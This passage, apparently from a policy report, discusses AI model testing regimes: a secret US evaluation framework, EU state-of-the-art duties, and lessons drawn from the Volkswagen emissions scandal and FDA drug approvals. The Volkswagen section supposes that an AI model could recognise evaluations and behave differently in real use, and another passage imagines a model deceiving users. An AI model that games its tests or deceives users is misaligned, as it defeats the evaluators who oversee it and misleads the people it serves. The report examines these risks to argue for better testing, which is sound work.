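Critics of voluntary programmes also object that outsiders can't verify them. The US federal framework for testing advanced models is an extreme case, because the White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Under the framework, developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

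The executive order behind the framework classifies the benchmarks for hacking ability and the threshold for deciding which models qualify. This is partly justified because a developer could train its models on a published benchmark. The order doesn't classify the framework itself, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

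Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so it does little about weaker developers. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the framework also misses the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

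Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the government is creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. If Thierer is right, companies face the pressure of a binding rule without being able to read it or challenge it in court. Others think the pressure is too weak because a company in a hurry can opt out, as The Next Web notes.

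The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so even if the testing is excellent, nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, act as independent assessors. This would allow an outside check without making the benchmarks public.

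### How voluntary practice becomes a duty

Because Article 55 ties evaluation to the state of the art, the legal minimum can rise without a change in the law. For example, if the AI Office came to see embedded assessments as state of the art for examining internal agents, a signatory of the Code that refused to host evaluators would have to show that its own methods were just as good.

The Act also has a more direct way to make voluntary commitments enforceable. Christoph explains that a company under investigation can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

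American courts have sometimes done the same without a statute. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, responsible for barges lost in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a suitable set was cheap and reliable. An AI developer that skips a cheap, well-known test might face a similar argument, even if its rivals skip the test too.

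Such mechanisms give leading companies mixed incentives. A company that already pays for embedded evaluators gains if its rivals have to pay for them too. That may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit law, although both may simply think audits are useful. A company that isn't sure it can afford a practice every year has a reason to try it quietly or not at all, because a public success could become a permanent requirement.

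WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for companies after the November elections, advises them to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The law firm expects the new Congress to question developers about how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

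A company can follow this advice and still test as much as before, because the advice concerns what it promises. But outsiders would know less about the tests, and in California a company that promises less in its framework also has a lower legal minimum to meet. The advice is also evidence that voluntary commitments can have legal consequences, since lawyers would be unlikely to warn clients about promises that nobody could use against them.

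Whether a state-of-the-art clause encourages better testing depends largely on who defines the state of the art. If regulators look only at what companies do, companies can keep the standard low by collectively failing to improve their testing. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry weaken its standards at once. Government institutes, nonprofits and universities have much less reason to hold back. When AISI publishes a better way to choose token budgets, it advances the state of the art even if no developer has adopted the method. The clause is therefore more likely to raise standards if regulators consider outside research.

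The mechanism could also slow down when the EU publishes its harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Companies could then show compliance by following it, and standards bodies usually take years to revise a standard. To avoid this, the standard would have to describe what a good evaluation achieves and leave the choice of tests open.

### Diesel cars that passed the official test

In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars that they had driven on American roads with portable testing equipment. They did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit that had expected the cars to do well. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the official laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed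 within the limit.

Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing the laboratory test and fully activated the emission controls only then. California's regulators followed up on the road measurements, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EU has since added a road test to its official procedure.

The comparison with AI holds in one important respect. A product that can tell a test from real use can pass any number of identical tests and still misbehave outside them, as an AI model might if it recognises an evaluation. The engineers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars in everyday use, and running the laboratory test for longer would not have worked. OpenAI tries to do something similar when it replays real conversations.

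Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Regulators can punish and deter deliberate deception, but the threat of a fine won't necessarily stop a model from behaving differently in tests, because its developer may not know that it does. The threat could still encourage the developer to check for this.

The failure was also unusually easy to detect. The cars polluted on ordinary drives, so a few drives were enough for the engineers to find it. A similarly small test of an AI system would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100 million conversations. Anyone can also buy a car and fit instruments to it, but outsiders can't examine a model that a company uses only internally.

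The compliance standard was useful in the Volkswagen case, even though the case is often described as a failure of compliance testing. The road measurements proved a violation because the law already limited nitrogen oxide emissions. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. An independent evaluator who finds that a model deceives its users in 2% of conversations has no comparable legal limit to cite.

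### Medicines that passed their trials

New medicines must meet a much stricter minimum standard than AI models. A company must show a regulator evidence from clinical trials before it can sell a drug. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) had a safety event after approval. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind of label warning) and 59 safety announcements. For half of the affected medicines, the first event came more than four years after approval.

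Sample size is part of the reason. A trial that gives a drug to 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. People outside trials are also often older, sicker or taking other drugs. AI developers face the same problem when millions of users do things that no tester tried. The study is good evidence that monitoring is still needed after release, even when the test before release is demanding. Most of the medicines stayed on sale with better information about their risks, so the study doesn't show that the trials failed.

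The researchers also found that medicines the agency approved close to its decision deadline had safety events roughly twice as often as others. Yet medicines with the shortest reviews, under 200 days, had fewer events than the rest, perhaps because the evidence for them was clear. AI regulators can apply a similar lesson to minimum testing periods. A short test of a minor update may be adequate, but a test that ends because the launch date has arrived deserves more suspicion.

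Long-term monitoring is easier for drugs than for AI models because an approved molecule stays the same. Doctors can collect reports about one drug for ten years and accumulate evidence about it. An AI developer may change its model several times in a year and replace it before a problem that takes four years to appear could be found.

AI developers can collect evidence far faster than drug regulators. A popular model can have more conversations in a day than most drugs have patients in a decade, and the developer has a record of many of them. Drug regulators have to wait for doctors and patients to report a problem, while an AI developer can search its records the same day. However, those records may never show harm that happens after the conversation ends, such as a bad decision based on the model's advice.
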